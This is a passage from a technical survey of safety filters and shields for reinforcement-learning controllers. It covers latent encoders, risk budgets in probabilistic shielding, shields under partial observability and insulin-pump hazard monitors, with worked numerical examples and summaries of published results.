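Consider any filter that makes one decision per cell. To accept none of the 20 hazards, it must refuse everything in B, C and D, including 50 of the 100 safe examples. Refusing only those three cells achieves exactly this rate, so 50% is the minimum. The same argument works for any number of cells. With $a_j$ safe examples and $b_j$ hazards in cell $j$, the minimum share of refused safe examples is the overlap

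$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The overlap is very sensitive to rare hazards. Accepting the two hazards in B would cut refusals from 50% to 20%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, since giving each example its own cell would make it zero for any encoder. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells. It doesn't limit how well a trained classifier can perform, because the classifier can make different decisions within one cell.

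### Comparing three encoders

Besides the classifier on the world model's latent and the separate safety encoder, Mootz and colleagues tested a third design, which uses the safety labels to help train the world model itself. In the table, every filter has an allowed miss rate of 2%.

| Measure | Classifier only | Labels in the world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
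| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards from the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder performed best on every measure, while adding labels to the world model changed little. The scene pairs are strong evidence that the separate encoder retained the block's position, because only that position differed within each pair.

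It is less clear why the separate encoder did better, because it also had a different network design and a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192, and each world model came from a single training run. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and block refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. So refusals depend both on whether the information is present and on how easily a classifier can use it.

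### Lost by the encoder or missing from the sensors

The block was visible in the camera images, so a new encoder could recover it. But if two states produce identical observations, their latents are identical too, and no encoder can recover the difference.

A high mutual-information score means that the safety information reached the latent, but a low one could mean that the sensor never measured it, the encoder dropped it, or the simple classifier failed to find it. The maze comparison suggests training a separate encoder to predict the safety labels directly from the raw observations, which is a better test. If this encoder distinguishes matched safe and unsafe scenes, the sensors are sufficient. If it fails, the information may be missing, though a better network might still find it.

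Retraining worked well in *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026), which trained encoders for a cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. Requiring the latent to reveal the cart's position reduced the error in reading that position from 14 cm to 0.6 cm. Encoders trained without this requirement predicted their own latents about as accurately, so prediction error did not show that they had lost the position. All these encoders received the exact state as input, which may be why the extra requirement helped more than adding labels did in the maze, where the encoder had to find the block in an image.

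### Which remedy addresses which gap

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer memory | Both | Past readings with traces of the hidden quantity |
| Maintained belief | Both | Informative readings and a model that includes the hidden quantity |
| Extra sensor in use | Both | A sensor that measures the hidden quantity |
| Extra sensor in training only | Part of an estimation gap | Actions with predictable effects on the hidden quantity |
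| Gathering information first | Both | A safe way to obtain it |
| Caution | Mainly a prediction gap | A fallback that is safe whatever the hidden quantity is |

Past glucose readings can reveal a meal because the meal has already made glucose rise, and Liu and colleagues use a short window of history for this purpose. But a hidden quantity is hard to estimate when it has little effect on the readings. If it shifts a reading's rate of change by only 1% of its own size, an error of 0.1 in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 in the estimate.

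Sometimes the observations contain no trace of the danger. The cart analysis includes a controller that observes only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. In two runs with identical pole readings throughout, the cart left one end of the track after 1.8 s in the first run and the other end after 9.0 s in the second, so remembering past readings could not help the controller tell the runs apart. If the hidden quantity fades instead of growing, the controller can stay safe by keeping an extra margin large enough to cover its remaining effect.

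Blocking actions can also make a controller's memory less reliable. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones that use memory to avoid traffic when tracking data are late or missing. After a supervisor temporarily took over, the memory contained less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision rose once the drone's policy regained control. Networks performed better when they also received the policy's last proposed action and a signal of whether the supervisor had replaced it. The best one reduced these later collisions by 74% compared with a standard memory network. A hazard predictor that relies on history should likewise record which actions the filter replaced.

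Maintaining a belief about a hidden quantity makes uncertainty about it explicit, but someone has to include that quantity in the model. A designer who knows that temperature matters can give the controller a distribution over temperatures. A world model trained only on colour images may not represent temperature, in which case it can't represent uncertainty about temperature either.

Even an accurate belief may leave the controller stuck. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) tested robots that didn't know their starting position and had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. In the task on a line, the most accurate position readings were available at the edge of that area. In the task on a plane, the robot could measure only its distance from an antenna. The table gives results from 100 runs per task.

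| Added to the basic controller | Line: reached goal | Line: stayed safe | Plane: reached goal | Plane: stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-based filter | 51% | 100% | 5% | 98% |
| Information gathering | 100% | 3% | 97% | 41% |
| Both | 99% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

The filter kept the robot safe but often left it too uncertain to approach the goal. Gathering information solved that problem but often took the robot into the forbidden area. Combining the filter with information gathering worked very well, although the robots had accurate models of their motion and sensors, which a learned controller often lacks.

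The survey *Active Visual Perception* (2025) gives practical examples of the same danger, such as a drone that flies closer to an unstable structure for a better view. It also points out that more observations can't resolve some kinds of uncertainty, so a controller may keep collecting views without learning what it needs.

Some information is available without moving. For example, the pump could ask whether the patient has eaten. The answer changes the hazard of a 3-unit dose from 30% to either 5% or 55%, so with a 10% limit the pump can give the dose in the first case and refuse it in the second. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Udupa and Fu, 2026) chooses sensor queries to reduce uncertainty about whether a violation will occur within the next $k$ steps. This targets the prediction gap more directly than learning everything about the current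 state. The method needs a probabilistic model of the system, and its monitor chooses only what to measure, so it doesn't compare the hazards of different control actions.

The simplest remedy is to use an extra sensor during operation, if one is available. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) tested a simulated walking robot that had to avoid up to two bins. The robot collided in 49% of runs without a filter, 30% with a camera-based filter and 18% when the filter also used lidar, which measures distance with lasers. With lidar alone, it collided in 20% of runs, so the camera added little. The bins were visible to the camera, and the lidar probably helped by measuring how far away they were.

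An extra sensor that is available only in training can teach a model what actions do, as the thermal images did for lifting. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator's true state to train the critics and the world model, then runs the policy on ordinary observations. On simulated robot tasks, this improved both safety and reward over existing methods. The paper also argues that agents trained without such information underestimate future risk, but its proof treats costs like rewards and assumes the highest value in every state. For a controller that tries to minimise cost, the proof's inequality reverses, so assuming that the controller will know the true state makes the future look safer than it will be.

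A cautious controller needs no new information, but it has to give up useful actions, and setting its threshold requires labels. The ordinary sensors can supply these labels after the event when there is a prediction gap, as the camera did for spilled rice, but for an estimation gap they must come from another sensor or a person.

The fallback must also be safe whatever the value of the hidden quantity. Stopping is safe whether the bottle is full or empty. An insulin pump has no equally safe fallback, because withholding insulin protects a patient who hasn't eaten but lets glucose rise in one who has.

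## Shields that block actions with too high a probability of violation

The predictors described so far learn an action's hazard from real or simulated outcomes. When engineers already know how a system behaves, they can calculate the hazard instead. A shield, in its original form, uses an explicit model to calculate the risk of every action in advance, then blocks those whose risk is too high. It doesn't have to learn from crashes, and it comes with a proof of safety, but the proof holds only if the model is correct.

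### Calculating the risk of every action

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation in roughly these steps:

1. Specify which states count as a violation.
2. Build a Markov decision process that includes only the features relevant to safety. For a Pac-Man player, these include the ghost's position but not the coins.
3. For each state and action, calculate the lowest probability of violation that any later policy could achieve.
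4. Block every action whose probability is above the limit.

Let $V_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already a violation, and for any other state $V_0(s)$ is 0. Then

$$\text{risk}_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h-1}(s'),\qquad V_h(s)=\min_a \text{risk}_h(s,a)$$

Value iteration applies these two equations repeatedly, for one step, then two, and so on.

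Suppose a drone is inspecting a wall in gusty wind. If it photographs the wall, it stays at the same distance with probability 0.8 and drifts one cell closer with probability 0.2. If it backs off, it moves one cell further away with probability 0.9 and drifts one cell closer with probability 0.1. Three cells from the wall there is no wind, so the drone can wait there safely, but it can't take photographs from there.

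| Steps counted | One cell away: back off | One cell away: inspect | Two cells away: back off | Two cells away: inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 28% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 28% | 1% | 2.8% |
| No limit | 11.0% | 28.8% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

For example, inspecting from two cells away has a three-step risk of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. With a 5% limit, a shield using the final row allows both actions two cells away and neither action one cell away.

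The risk estimates approach their final values from below, so stopping early understates the risk. After two steps, a 2.5% limit would allow an inspection from two cells, although its full risk is 3.1%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore also computes an estimate that approaches from above, and builds the shield from that upper estimate.

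Engineers who don't trust the probabilities can assume the worst possible behaviour from the environment. Under that assumption, a gust could push the drone into the wall from one or two cells away, whatever action it took. The shield would therefore keep the drone three cells away, which would be safe but would prevent it from ever taking a photograph.

### Before or after the controller chooses

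A shield that acts before the controller chooses an action gives it a list of permitted actions. This requires a learning algorithm that can use the list as a mask, as some versions of PPO can. A shield that acts after the controller chooses works with any learning algorithm. If the chosen action is too risky, the shield replaces it with the safest action, the permitted action with the highest estimated reward, or a fixed action such as braking.

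When a shield replaces an action, the learner needs to know which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the drone proposes an inspection from one cell away and the shield makes it back off, so it earns nothing. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend linking the reward to the action that the shield chose. If the drone linked the zero reward to the inspection instead, it would wrongly learn that inspecting earns nothing, and the mistake could spread to its estimates for two cells away, where inspecting is allowed.

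Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) does the opposite and credits the proposed action. Either approach can work. Crediting the proposed action gives correct estimates while the shield stays the same, because the shield is then in effect part of the environment, and in that environment an inspection from one cell away earns nothing. The estimates become wrong if someone later relaxes the shield. Crediting the executed action keeps the estimates correct for the physical drone, but it gives the drone little reason to stop proposing blocked actions, so it may always depend on the shield. Masking avoids the question of which action to credit, because the drone always carries out the action it chose.

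### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit allows every action whose risk is below a fixed value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed a relative limit, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. The table compares a 10% absolute limit, a relative limit of twice the lowest risk, and a combination of the two. The combination applies the 10% limit but, if no action passes, allows actions whose risk is within 5 percentage points of the lowest.

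| Risks of the three actions | 10% limit allows | Twice the lowest allows | Combination allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 30% | 2%, 5% | 2% | 2%, 5% |
| 30%, 35%, 60% | None | All three | 30%, 35% |
| 0%, 0.1%, 30% | 0%, 0.1% | 0% | 0%, 0.1% |

A relative limit, set as a multiple of the lowest risk among the available actions, is strict in safe situations and lenient in dangerous ones, which is usually the opposite of what is needed. If one action has no risk, the limit is zero, and the shield blocks even an action with a 0.1% risk. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, every task could start with a policy that had no risk, so a relative limit allowed no risk at all.

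A shield that used a fixed margin above the lowest risk often blocked either nothing or every risky action. In one task, a controller had to serve requests without running out of battery. A controller that ignored safety ran out 47.9% of the time, and this shield left that rate unchanged even when the target was 1%.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the combination, which seems the most sensible of the three. The margin should be small because it applies only when every action is already too risky. Pranger and Könighofer set it to zero, so the shield then allows only the safest actions.

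The two authors also show how to use a shield in practice, on small grid worlds based on the MiniGrid library. Their software writes the model automatically, calculates all the risks once and masks the blocked actions during training. Changing the limit only requires comparing the stored risks with a new number. In one task, a robot crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. They tried limits of 1% and 0.1%, and a stricter limit keeps the robot further from the lava. With either limit, the robot earned a high reward early in training and had few violations, while an unshielded robot kept falling into the lava throughout training.

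Könighofer and colleagues found that a shield's limit can be too strict. In their simulation, a drone delivered parcels in wind, and the shield limited the probability of a crash within 20 steps. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way around the buildings and received less reward. Drones with a 3% or 5% limit also learned faster than drones with no shield.

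### Small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Under a 5% limit, the inspection drone can photograph the wall from two cells away any number of times, since each inspection has a risk of 3.1%. That figure is calculated as if the drone headed for safety straight after each inspection, which it never does. One inspection in five ends with a gust that pushes the drone closer to the wall, and it then has a 10% chance of crashing as it backs off. So 2% of inspections lead to a crash, and over 50 inspections the chance of a crash is 64%.

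Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness. Their shield ignores risks already taken and allows an action if the limit can still be met from that point on. They argue that counting past risks makes a shield conservative and hard to compute, and penalises the controller for dangers it has already escaped.

The simplest remedy is to divide the total limit among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if a safe backup policy meets the total limit from the start, and the step limits add up to no more than that total, the whole run meets it too. But dividing a 5% total equally over 50 decisions allows only 0.1% each, which rules out any inspection from two cells away.

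Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall track a risk budget instead. The state includes a number $q$, the highest probability of a future violation that the controller may still incur. Before acting, the controller also chooses a budget $q(s')$ for each state that might come next, subject to

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q,\qquad q(s')\ge V(s')$$

The average of the new budgets can't exceed the old one, and each must be large enough for the safest policy from that state.

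Suppose the drone starts two cells away with a budget of 5%. If it inspects, there is a 0.2 chance that a gust pushes it closer, where even the safest policy has an 11.0% chance of crashing. Allowing for this uses 0.2 × 11.0% = 2.2 percentage points of the budget. The remaining 2.8 points allow a budget of 2.8% / 0.8 = 3.5% if the drone stays where it is, enough for another inspection, which needs 3.1%. If there is still no gust, the budget falls to 1.6% and the drone has to back off. Its total chance of crashing is 4.7%.

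The shield guarantees that the total probability of reaching an unsafe state stays within the chosen limit, both during and after training. This guarantee requires a finite number of states, known probabilities for everything relevant to safety, full observation of the state, and a starting state from which the limit is achievable. The controller may also choose at random between actions within the limit, as in ProSh, which uses a learned cost critic instead of a known model.

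In tests on small simulated tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded controller stayed within its limit throughout training. It got more reward than CPO and a version of PPO that penalises violations, neither of which learned a good policy on every task. But on two bridge-crossing tasks it learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO, because it had to find a longer and safer route.

Having the controller commit to a budget for each outcome also avoids a problem identified by Heck and colleagues, who prove that no shield can enforce a limit on the total probability of violation for every policy without ever interfering with a safe one. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin flip sends a robot to room A or room B, each of which has one safe action and one that certainly causes a violation. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that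 takes it in both always causes a violation. When a robot in room A proposes the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in B, so it must either risk interfering with a policy that meets the limit or risk allowing one that doesn't.

The proposed solution starts by allowing only the safest actions, then allows more between episodes as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In the battery task with a 1% target, this kept the risk at 1.0% and allowed 79% of choices, compared with 77% for a shield that allowed no risk. Memory can make a larger difference to how much a shield allows. In a drone delivery task with a 20% limit, a shield built from logged choices allowed 66% of them when it used the full history, but 24% when it used only the current state.

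### When the state is uncertain

These shields look up the risk for a known state. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given its past observations and actions. It allows an action only if, whatever observation follows, some policy can still avoid a violation from every state that remains possible.

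If the list of possible transitions is complete, any controller that obeys the shield has zero probability of a violation. This guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each transition is, and it still holds if the list includes some that never happen. Carr and colleagues also guarantee that the controller eventually reaches its goal if the list is exact and the controller keeps trying every permitted action. In their experiments, giving the learner the list of possible states without the shield did not make exploration safe. After training, they could gradually remove the shield without losing the improved performance.

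Ignoring probabilities makes the shield very cautious. In the first example, the shield on an insulin pump that can't detect whether the patient has eaten would have to block every dose, including zero units, which carries a 2% risk without a meal. It would treat a one-in-a-million chance of a meal the same as an even chance.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use probabilities but allow for errors in them. They consider a system with known dynamics and a neural network that sometimes misreports the system's state. They use labelled examples to calculate a confidence interval for how often the network gives each report in each state. The shield then tracks a range of beliefs about the state instead of a single belief.

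For example, suppose a pump's belief in a meal is between 40 and 60%, and a meal detector gives a positive signal. The detector responds to 70–90% of meals and gives false signals 20–40% of the time when there is no meal. The lowest possible belief after the signal is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}=54\%$$

and the highest is 87%. If 3 units are acceptable only after a meal, the shield uses the 54%. With the midpoint of each range, the belief would be 73%, so a rule requiring 70% confidence would allow the dose.

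Let $\beta$ be the required probability that an action is acceptable, and let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in its safe set for one step. If the system starts in that set, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps})\ge(\beta\gamma)^H$$

with a chosen level of confidence that the intervals contain the true error rates. It assumes a finite model and error rates that stay within the intervals during use. The bound falls quickly with time. With $\beta$ = 0.95 and $\gamma$ = 1, it promises only 36% safety over 20 steps. A promise of 95% would need $\beta$ = 0.997.

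The table shows the lowest failure rate that each shield achieved in 200 simulated runs per setting, followed by the share of runs that got stuck because the shield blocked every action. The aircraft had to use a camera to stay aligned with a runway, and the robot had to cross a grid of 50 states with only three possible observations.

| Shield | Aircraft: failed | Aircraft: stuck | Robot: failed | Robot: stuck |
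|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |

Using a range of beliefs reduced failures in both tasks. In the robot task, however, the share of runs that finished safely fell from 32% to 14%, so much of the extra safety came from stopping. That is acceptable only where stopping is harmless. The shield of Carr and colleagues blocked nearly all aircraft runs from the first step and left 98–99% of robot runs stuck. Tracking the range was also too slow for even models of only 82 and 344 states.

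### Learning the model from data

A shield built on estimated transition probabilities alone may allow too much risk. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each probability and apply the risk budget to the worst case within those ranges. The total risk stays within the limit if the ranges contain the true values, which they do with a chosen level of confidence.

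Suppose the drone drifted closer in 20 of 100 recorded inspections. The 95% confidence interval for the probability of drifting closer is about 13% to 29%. At 29%, inspecting from two cells away has a risk of 4.0%, compared with 3.1% at the estimated 20%. With 2,000 drifts in 10,000 inspections, the worst-case risk is 3.2%, so more data makes the shield less restrictive. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses worst-case probabilities, but it limits the risk of each action separately, without counting past risk, so the total risk can still build up over many actions.

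*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies shielding to systems with continuous states and unknown dynamics. The shield uses a learned Gaussian process, a model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the controller took that action and a simple backup controller then took over. It allows the action if the system would very probably stay safe and return to an invariant set, a region where the backup can keep it indefinitely. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

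If the permitted risks at each step add up to $\epsilon$, the probability of staying safe for the whole run is at least $1-\epsilon$. This guarantee requires the system to start in the invariant set and the backup to be able to keep it there despite any disturbance or sensor noise the model allows for. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that such a backup and set are available. The guarantee also requires an accurate estimate of uncertainty. If a total risk of 5% is divided equally over 1,000 steps, the permitted risk at each step is one in 20,000. The method approximates the uncertainty after each predicted step with a normal distribution, and such approximations are often least reliable for very rare events.

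A model can also become wrong because conditions change. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) consider robots for which friction, mass or gravity can vary between runs. Their model predicts motion as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and it recalculates the weights from recent movements without retraining. The shield samples several actions, predicts where each would lead and rejects those that would come too close to danger. It bases the safety margin on recent prediction errors.

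On simulated robots, this gave a better balance of reward and safety than existing methods, including under conditions absent from training. But the guarantee only links prediction errors to a bound on the long-run average rate of violations, so any particular run may still be unsafe. Like the filter of Cao and Bansal, the method can adapt only after it has observed a change.

### Calculated and learned risks compared

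The probability of a violation can be calculated even for actions missing from the records, such as a car holding its speed 40 m from an obstacle. The shield also starts protecting the controller at the first training step, before a safety critic has learned much.

The main obstacle is the number of states. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall handled a Pac-Man game with over 100,000 states, and Könighofer and colleagues mention methods that handle billions. But it takes eight numbers to describe the positions and velocities of two cars on a flat surface, and dividing each into 100 levels gives 10¹⁶ states. A camera image contains far more information. Latent safety filters can work from images because they learn a compressed model, but they lose the proof of safety.

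The proof also doesn't cover errors in the model. Suppose the wind at the wall is stronger than the engineers assumed, so that the drone drifts closer in 30% of inspections instead of 20%, and in 20% of attempts to back off instead of 10%. A drone that follows its 5% risk budget exactly would then crash 14% of the time. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

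A hazard predictor trained on real flights would eventually learn the higher risk, but only after some crashes. The engineers could find the shield's error without a crash by counting how often the drone drifts. An explicit model has this advantage because engineers can check its separate parts against ordinary, safe operation.

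## Predicting the hazard of a dose in medicine

Nobody can measure in advance how strongly a particular patient will respond to a dose. Sensitivity to insulin, for example, differs between people and changes during the day, and an insulin pump usually can't detect meals. Insulin also works for hours, so each dose adds to the effect of earlier ones. Withholding it isn't a safe default, because high blood glucose damages tissue and in extreme cases kills.

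Diabetes researchers often combine both dangers in one number, the risk index. For a glucose reading $G$ in mg/dL, it is

$$r=10\left[1.509\left((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\right)\right]^2$$

Readings of 70 and 180 mg/dL both score about 7.7, and readings of 50 and 250 both score about 22. A reading 20 mg/dL below the normal range therefore scores about the same as one 70 mg/dL above it.

### Insulin that has yet to act

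Insulin on board is the amount of insulin from past doses that is still active. If the pump gave a dose $b_k$ at time $k$, the total at time $t$ is

$$\text{IOB}(t)=\sum_k b_k\,K(t-k)$$

where $K$ is the share of a dose that remains after a given time. In a simple version, $K$ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over four hours.

Suppose a patient who hasn't eaten has a blood glucose of 110 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 40 mg/dL. The pump's background insulin exactly balances the glucose that the liver releases. The patient received 2 units three hours ago, so 0.5 units are still active, and the candidate action is to give 1 more unit.

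| Time after the decision | Active insulin without a dose | Glucose without a dose | Active insulin after 1 unit | Glucose after 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 110 | 1.50 | 110 |
| 3 minutes | 0.48 | 109 | 1.46 | 108.5 |
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 100 | 1.13 | 95 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 90 | 0.75 | 80 |
| 2 hours | 0 | 90 | 0.50 | 70 |
| 4 hours | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |

With the new dose, the 1.5 active units will lower glucose by 60 mg/dL, but the reading will drop below 70 only after two hours. The risk score of Liu and colleagues appears to predict 3 minutes ahead, when the two choices differ by 0.5 mg/dL. A score with a one-hour horizon would also rate both as safe.

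Small doses can build up in the same way. If a pump gave 1 unit of insulin every hour, the patient would soon have 2.5 units active after each dose, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL.

### Dosing patients the controller has never treated

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether a controller that learns to treat one patient safely is also safe for others. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, and type 2, in which it makes some but responds to it weakly. Every five minutes, the controller can recommend an insulin dose, a meal or both. Its inputs include insulin on board and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The patient's physiology is hidden, but the meal information makes the task easier than the one Liu and colleagues set.

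The study trained eight safe-learning algorithms (CPO, PCPO, RCPO, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, FOCOPS, CRPO and CUP), which are designed to maximise reward while keeping the total safety cost below a limit. Each learned on one virtual patient per group, with groups defined by age and type of diabetes, and then treated nine others for a simulated week.

Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients' blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83 to 89% of the time. On new patients, the time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and the average risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. PCPO kept even the training patients in range only 37% of the time. Training on one patient per group simulates a shortage of data, but it also makes a large gap between training and new patients likely. Training on many virtual patients would probably narrow the gap.

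Kwon and colleagues then added a shield without retraining the controllers. The shield takes the doses that the policy rates most highly, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair. It flags a pair if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper limit set somewhat below 180. The forecasting network was tested up to two hours ahead.

The lower limit leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL for forecast error. If the forecast has a 95% probability of being too high by no more than 10 mg/dL, a dose that passes has at least a 95% probability of keeping glucose at or above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period.

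The network learns several patterns of glucose change and weights them to fit each patient's recent readings. In the main test, its typical error was 4.4 mg/dL. In a separate test on unseen data, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, and exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10%. The network learned from doses that one trained policy chose, so its forecasts for other doses may be worse. These tests didn't check whether it ranked different doses correctly from the same starting point.

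The shield makes a flagged dose less likely without ruling it out. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the dose's probability, using whichever penalty worked best for that algorithm in validation. With a penalty of 5, a controller that would have chosen the dose 99% of the time still chooses it about 40% of the time, and the guarantee doesn't cover flagged doses that are still chosen.

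The shield also has fixed clinical rules. Below 60 mg/dL, it calls for carbohydrate and suppresses insulin. Between 70 and 180, it discourages all but the two lowest dose levels. It turns off the forecasts between 60 and 80, where small errors led to repeated corrections. The simulator's own rules, such as no insulin below 70 and an hour between doses, apply with or without the shield. Kwon and colleagues never ran the shield's fixed rules without the learned forecasts, so it is unclear how much the forecasts contributed.

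They compared it with a separate shield made entirely of fixed rules. That shield gives carbohydrate when glucose is below 70, withholds insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is active. The table shows time in range, the rate of low-glucose events and the rate of high-glucose events, in that order, for new patients.

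| Patients and algorithm | No shield | Fixed-rule shield | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, CPO | 81.7% / 12.4% / 0.3% | 82.7% / 1.8% / 7.1% | 86.9% / 5.5% / 0.2% |
| Type 1, PPO-Lag | 78.7% / 13.3% / 2.0% | 73.2% / 3.5% / 14.2% | 85.8% / 4.0% / 2.4% |
| Type 2 with pump, CPO | 82.3% / 8.8% / 2.1% | 78.6% / 3.5% / 8.3% | 95.2% / 3.9% / 0.4% |
| Type 2 with pump, PPO-Lag | 80.1% / 6.2% / 2.4% | 72.6% / 3.7% / 10.4% | 93.6% / 3.0% / 1.1% |

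The predictive shield gave the best time in range in all four cases. The paper's headline gain of 13 to 14% applies only to these two algorithms in type 2 patients with a pump. The gains were 5 to 7 points in type 1 patients and about 4 points in type 2 patients without a pump.

If only low glucose counts as a violation, however, the fixed rules were safer for type 1 patients. They led to fewer lows than the predictive shield with all eight algorithms, but also to more high glucose. Which shield is better depends on how much weight high glucose gets.

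The main tests assume that patients follow every recommendation. When patients followed only half, the predictive shield still raised time in range by 2 to 5 points.

### Rules for when a command is unsafe

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and software that sets the dose. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) defines a command as unsafe if it moves the patient into a state that will become dangerous unless a later command corrects it. This definition does not involve calculating a probability.

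Their monitor judges a command by the glucose level, the insulin on board and the direction in which each is changing. One rule forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is above a threshold and rising. The rules distinguish between decreasing, increasing, stopping and maintaining insulin, but not between dose sizes. Experts write the rules, and an algorithm learns each patient's thresholds from simulations with deliberate software faults.

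The tests used two simulators with ten virtual patients each and 882 faults per patient. Each run lasted about 12 hours, with no meals or exercise. The table compares the monitor with two learned classifiers and with a physiological model that forecasts only the next reading, five minutes ahead. All four triggered the same fixed responses.

| Monitor | F1 score in each simulator | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
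|---|---|---|---|
| Context rules | 0.97 / 0.98 | 54% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 / 0.62 | 40% | 227 |
| Neural network | 0.86 / 0.67 | 39% | 177 |
| Next-reading forecast | 0.73 / 0.96 | 4% | 123 |

The context rules gave about two hours' warning on average, at least 1.6 hours more than the next-reading forecast. That forecast had a good F1 score in the second simulator but prevented almost no hazards, as the insulin-on-board example would suggest. The learned classifiers warned earlier than the context rules, but their false alarms led to many harmful corrections.

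The high F1 scores somewhat overstate performance because they count individual time steps, most of which are easy to classify. When results are counted by run, the context rules raised a false alarm in 10 to 12% of runs without a hazard. The rules also depend on thresholds learned from the individual patient. In three patients, thresholds learned from other people missed 21 to 28% of hazards, while the patient's own thresholds missed 0 to 2%.

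The monitor prevented only 54% of hazards, partly because a pump can't remove insulin it has already given. Its fixed response, either no insulin or a set maximum dose, was also crude. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) replaced this response with a system that, when it forecasts a hazard, plans a path for glucose back to the target range and calculates doses to follow it. They considered testing every possible action but judged that it could take too long. In simulations, again without meals, the system prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a rule-based method and 52.7% for a purely learned one.

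### Pumps that stop insulin before a low

*The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* describes insulin pumps already on the market that predict low glucose from recent readings and the insulin still active in the body, then stop the background insulin. The review *Severe Hypoglycemia* gives the rule for one model, the MiniMed 640G. It usually stops insulin when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of the patient's low limit and is predicted to be only 20 mg/dL above that limit in 30 minutes. If the patient does nothing, insulin resumes within two hours.

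Unlike the learned controllers, these pumps have been tested in trials on real patients. The systematic review *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes* found 11 studies, 10 of them randomised, of pumps that stop insulin when blood sugar is low or before it gets low. The studies had 1,130 participants. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave equipment or other support to three more. Another review, *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, concludes that stopping insulin before blood sugar gets low prevents more episodes of low blood sugar than stopping it once blood sugar is already low.

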